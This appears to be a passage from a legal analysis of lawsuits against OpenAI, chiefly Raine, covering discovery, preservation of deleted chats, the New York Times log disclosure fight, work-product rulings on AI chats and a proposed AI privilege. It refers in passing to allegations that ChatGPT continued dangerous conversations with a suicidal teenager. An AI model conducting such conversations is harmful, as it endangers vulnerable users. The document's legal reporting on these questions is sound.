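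The request is relevant to the case. If OpenAI wants to prove that Adam appealed to people around him, or that he was in danger for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, it needs witnesses, because his messages alone cannot establish how those people responded. California also allows parties to seek information that is not itself admissible if it may lead to admissible evidence.

But a guest list is a poor way to find those witnesses. It would include people who barely knew Adam and came to support his parents, and might leave out a friend who had heard from him in his last week. OpenAI could have asked the Raines to name his close friends, teachers and doctors, or started with the people he mentions in the log. In December it said it would seek only information relevant to the case, but much of what it had already requested about the memorial is hard to reconcile with that promise.

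### The case since February 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined *Raine* to 11 other suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding number 5431. California uses these proceedings to put similar suits from different counties before one judge. Plaintiffs in seven other cases had petitioned for coordination and included *Raine* in their request. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over the Soelberg killing, opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).

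The order does not give the Raines' reasons. They had filed first and already had OpenAI's answer, so they had the most to lose from waiting for newer cases. There was also disagreement about how alike the suits were. The other plaintiffs had argued that OpenAI would raise the same defences in every case, but its answer in *Raine* depends heavily on facts about one boy's history. Coordination makes sense for questions about how OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT, but it can't resolve what a particular user's log shows.

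Murphy paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them together. During the pause, the parties could not file motions over discovery or challenge each other's pleadings, though they still had to discuss outstanding discovery disputes in good faith. The order made OpenAI's own request for a stay unnecessary, so Murphy took the 19 February hearing on that request off the calendar.

The coordinated cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. California's rules give a judge in his position an active role in managing discovery, motions and trials, so disputes over the logs will normally go to him. The San Francisco Focal counted 33 suits in December 2026, almost three times the number in Murphy's order.

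Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still disputed in May 2026, when National Law Review published *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, also treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as undecided. No trial date for *Raine* has been found, nor any ruling on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

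## Keeping, disclosing and protecting users' chats in litigation

The Raines could quote Adam's chats because they were still in his account when the family opened his phone. If he had deleted them, the family would have depended on OpenAI's copies and on whether the law required the company to keep them.

### When a company has to keep chats

In the United States, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, even if they would normally delete it. In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act against a party that loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable care, if nothing can replace them. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of those records.

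This duty conflicts with OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The conflict reached court in the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. The Times and other news organisations later complained that OpenAI was deleting chats they might need as evidence.

Ona Wang, the federal magistrate judge handling discovery in the case, refused in January 2025 to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not told her whether it would keep those chats without an order, and the news organisations had argued that users had deleted a great many. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted",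 even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered outside developers who used OpenAI's models, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users based only on speculation that the plaintiffs might find something useful. It appealed, and meanwhile kept the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

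The objection was reasonable because the order covered a vast number of people with no connection to the case. But Wang had invited a narrower solution in January, and OpenAI had not committed to one.

The two sides agreed in October 2025 to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) set the end date at 26 September, about four and a half months after the preservation order began. OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, most of them news sites. The agreement does not change the parties' duties under Rule 37(e).

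### Deleted and temporary chats

Neither users nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Temporary chats don't appear in the history unless the user saves them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A family searching a user's phone would therefore not find deleted chats or unsaved temporary ones.

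The Raines got into Adam's phone about a week after he died. That would have left them roughly three weeks to ask OpenAI to save anything he had deleted on his last day, and less time for earlier deletions, but they did not suspect ChatGPT. The preservation order would probably also have come too late, because OpenAI's 30-day retention period for a chat deleted on 11 April ended on 11 May, two days before Wang signed the order.

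Nothing public suggests that Adam deleted chats or used temporary ones. If he did, both sides' counts probably leave them out. Relatives can also destroy evidence by accident, because deleting a dead person's account starts the same 30-day period.

Any deleted chats are more likely to have been kept in the Soelberg case, because the deaths were in early August 2025, while the preservation order was in force. If Soelberg had a consumer account and deleted chats that summer, OpenAI should still have them. The company says it can use the stored data only to meet legal obligations, which would presumably include a court order in the lawsuits over those deaths.

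### The fight over 20 million chats

The news organisations also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept routinely. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage and told the court that it could not search their text without decompressing them first, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. In May 2025 the news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The news organisations asked the court for 120 million in July, then accepted 20 million but reserved the right to seek more.

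In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs asked for all 20 million conversations. Wang ruled for the plaintiffs in November and refused to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Chats that reproduce a news article are relevant to the infringement claims. Other chats are relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because they show how people use ChatGPT. Wang called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found that three safeguards protected them well enough:

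- The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI holds. (National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts it at 0.5%, but 20 million out of tens of billions is 0.2% at most.)
- OpenAI would de-identify the chats, removing names and other details that could show who wrote them.
- A protective order limited who could see the chats and what they could do with them.

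Stein added that the law did not require Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He was reviewing her orders only for clear error or a mistake of law, so he did not have to decide whether handing over all 20 million chats was the best solution.

OpenAI (2025) argued in its December brief that nearly all of the sample was irrelevant. The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations had a specific connection to the plaintiffs' work, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. The company proposed to find these with search terms and text matching, and to study the rest with classifiers that label a chat's subject without showing anyone its text. It also pointed out that the people who wrote the chats had no part in the case and no chance to object.

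OpenAI relied on a 2010 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein distinguished the case because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. That distinction answers only part of the objection, because someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce has not chosen to share it with the New York Times's lawyers.

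De-identification also doesn't guarantee anonymity. OpenAI told the court that its process would not remove private details that do not directly identify anyone, such as medical or financial information. Together, such details can reveal who someone is. In 2006, after AOL released the search histories of 650,000 users without their names, two New York Times reporters identified one of them. Adam's log would be easier to trace, because anyone who had read about the case would recognise it without his name.

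The plaintiffs still had a good reason to want the whole sample, because if OpenAI ran the searches, they could not easily check what it had missed.

That concern has since become more pressing. OpenAI says it complied with the order for 20 million logs, using controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered". These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The total is now 108 million, close to the 120 million the news organisations first asked the court for.

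In July the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier statements. These are allegations, and there is no known ruling on them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a timeline that runs to 30 October 2026, does not list the March order or the sanctions motion.

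### Adam's chats and other users' chats

Few of the objections to disclosing strangers' chats apply to Adam's. His parents chose to make parts of his log public, and the court needs to know whose chats they are, so de-identifying them would serve no purpose. The main remaining concern is the privacy of living people he wrote about, which redactions or a protective order can protect.

The copyright ruling could matter to the Raines if they seek other users' chats, such as a sample of conversations about suicide from the weeks before and after OpenAI changed its rules on 12 February 2025.

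Stein's reasoning would support such a request, because it treats chats unconnected to the plaintiffs as relevant when they show how the product behaves. But his reasoning does not bind a California court, and California's constitution contains an express right to privacy that judges weigh in discovery disputes. Conversations about suicide are far more sensitive than a random sample of chats. The method OpenAI proposed in New York might suit this case better. Classifiers could count how often ChatGPT gave a hotline number or continued a dangerous conversation, and experts could check the counts against a few thousand de-identified chats.

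### Privilege and work product

Conversations with a chatbot have no general privilege, meaning a legal right to keep them out of evidence. American law grants privileges to particular relationships, such as those between client and lawyer or patient and therapist. California's Evidence Code leaves it to the legislature to create new ones, so Judge Schulman could not create a chatbot privilege for the suits in San Francisco.

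A separate protection, work product, covers material prepared for a lawsuit. In 2026, several courts considered whether it extends to chats with an AI. One of these cases was *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), in which prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording his chats with Claude when they searched his home.

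Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' chats to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers also had not told him to consult Claude for legal advice. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Rakoff rejected the work product claim because that doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had produced the documents on his own.

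On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Patti (2026) reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, a civil suit in Michigan. Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the companies she was suing asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti held that the request was too late and sought irrelevant material. Even without those problems, he wrote, work product would protect her chats. He described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons". A person gives up work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and typing material into ChatGPT doesn't meet either condition.

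In the Nassau County case, John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer in a New York commercial dispute, asked the court to block his opponents' subpoena to OpenAI for his prompts, uploads and ChatGPT's replies. Fischer (2026) quashed it on 4 June in *Assini v Hayward*, following *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado decision that a self-represented person can reasonably expect some privacy when using AI to prepare a case. A day earlier, the Texas Business Court had also treated a litigant's ChatGPT conversations as work product, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*.

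The New York test Fischer cites protects material prepared *solely* for litigation, but the subpoena covered any chat that mentioned the plaintiffs or their company. She does not explain why chats that might have had another purpose deserved the same protection.

New England Biz Law Update (2026) attributes the different results to whether a case is civil or criminal and to who used the AI. The user's role explains more, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without their instructions, while Warner and Recchio were doing their own legal work. The federal civil rule that Patti applied also protects material a party prepares, even if no lawyer asked for it. A civil case in which a represented person consulted a chatbot on their own would be harder to decide than either Warner or Heppner.

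The judges disagree about confidentiality. Rakoff cited Stein's order in saying that users lack a substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose to an AI company, while *Morgan* held that data collection by the provider does not end every expectation of privacy. But Rakoff was discussing attorney-client privilege, which sharing with an outsider usually destroys, while work-product protection survives more kinds of sharing.

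None of these rulings would protect chats like Adam's, because he was not preparing for a lawsuit. The work product doctrine could protect the Raines' own analysis of his log. If a consultant ran the moderation classifier for their lawyers, California law would probably shield that work until the lawyers decided to call the consultant as an expert witness. OpenAI might have to wait until then to learn how the Raines got the 377 flags.

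### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, can stop some online services from giving civil litigants the content of a user's communications. It has no exception for ordinary civil subpoenas, so litigants usually have to get messages from the user or with the user's consent. In 2012, a federal judge in California quashed a subpoena to Facebook from the family of Sahar Daftary, who had died in a fall in England. The family had hoped her account would show her state of mind.

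Whether the Act covers ChatGPT is unsettled. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store and process customers' data. ChatGPT processes data, but the protection for processing services applies only if the provider may not access the content for other purposes. OpenAI's use of some consumer chats to train its models could put those chats outside the Act. A California appeals court used similar reasoning about Snap and Meta in 2024, though the state's Supreme Court then agreed to review the decision. If the Act treats OpenAI as the intended recipient of a user's message, it would let OpenAI disclose the message voluntarily.

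Fischer did not mention the Act when she quashed the subpoena to OpenAI. OpenAI also did not cite it in its December 2025 brief against producing the 20 million logs, even though a judge in the same New York court had relied on it in 2008 to keep YouTube users' private videos from Viacom. OpenAI's lawyers may have thought the argument was weak, or may not have wanted a ruling on it.

The Act is unlikely to keep Adam's log out of his parents' case, because they already have it. Massachusetts' highest court held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that the administrator of a dead user's estate can consent to disclosure, which may help families who don't have the chats. If the Act applies, Suzanne Adams's estate may need the consent of her son's estate to get his chats from OpenAI.

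### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that Altman called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, during the dispute over the preservation order. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The Raines did not sue until August, so he was not responding to their case.

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and some of them have no therapist. They may say less if they fear that an opponent in a divorce or custody case could read their chats. A suicidal person who holds back for that reason could miss a chance to get help. Users can also lose their privacy in a lawsuit they know nothing about, as with the 20 million logs.

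Rakoff, however, quotes the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". Lawyers and therapists owe duties to the people who confide in them and can lose their licences, whereas a chatbot has no such duties and no licence to lose. A company that wanted the privilege without those duties would be asking for a lot.

A chatbot privilege's effect on families would depend on who controlled it. California's therapist privilege passes to a dead patient's personal representative and has an exception for suits like the Raines'. A chatbot privilege with the same rule and exception would not have stopped the Raines from using Adam's log. Suzanne Adams's estate would be in a weaker position, because control of the privilege would pass to the estate of the man who killed her. Her estate would have to rely on an exception for lawsuits over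 a death or for dangerous patients.

Evidence from other users would be at greater risk. California therapists must assert the privilege for absent patients. If the same duty applied to OpenAI, the company would have to oppose requests for other users' chats, even when a family needed them to show that ChatGPT had repeatedly given dangerous replies. Its opposition would protect both its users and its own defence, and a judge would have trouble telling which mattered more to the company.

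A privilege could avoid much of this if it belonged to the user alone and did not apply in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by the chatbot. It could still keep someone's chats from a spouse or an employer. De-identification and protective orders would then have to protect strangers' chats, and judges would need to demand more of both than Wang did in New York.
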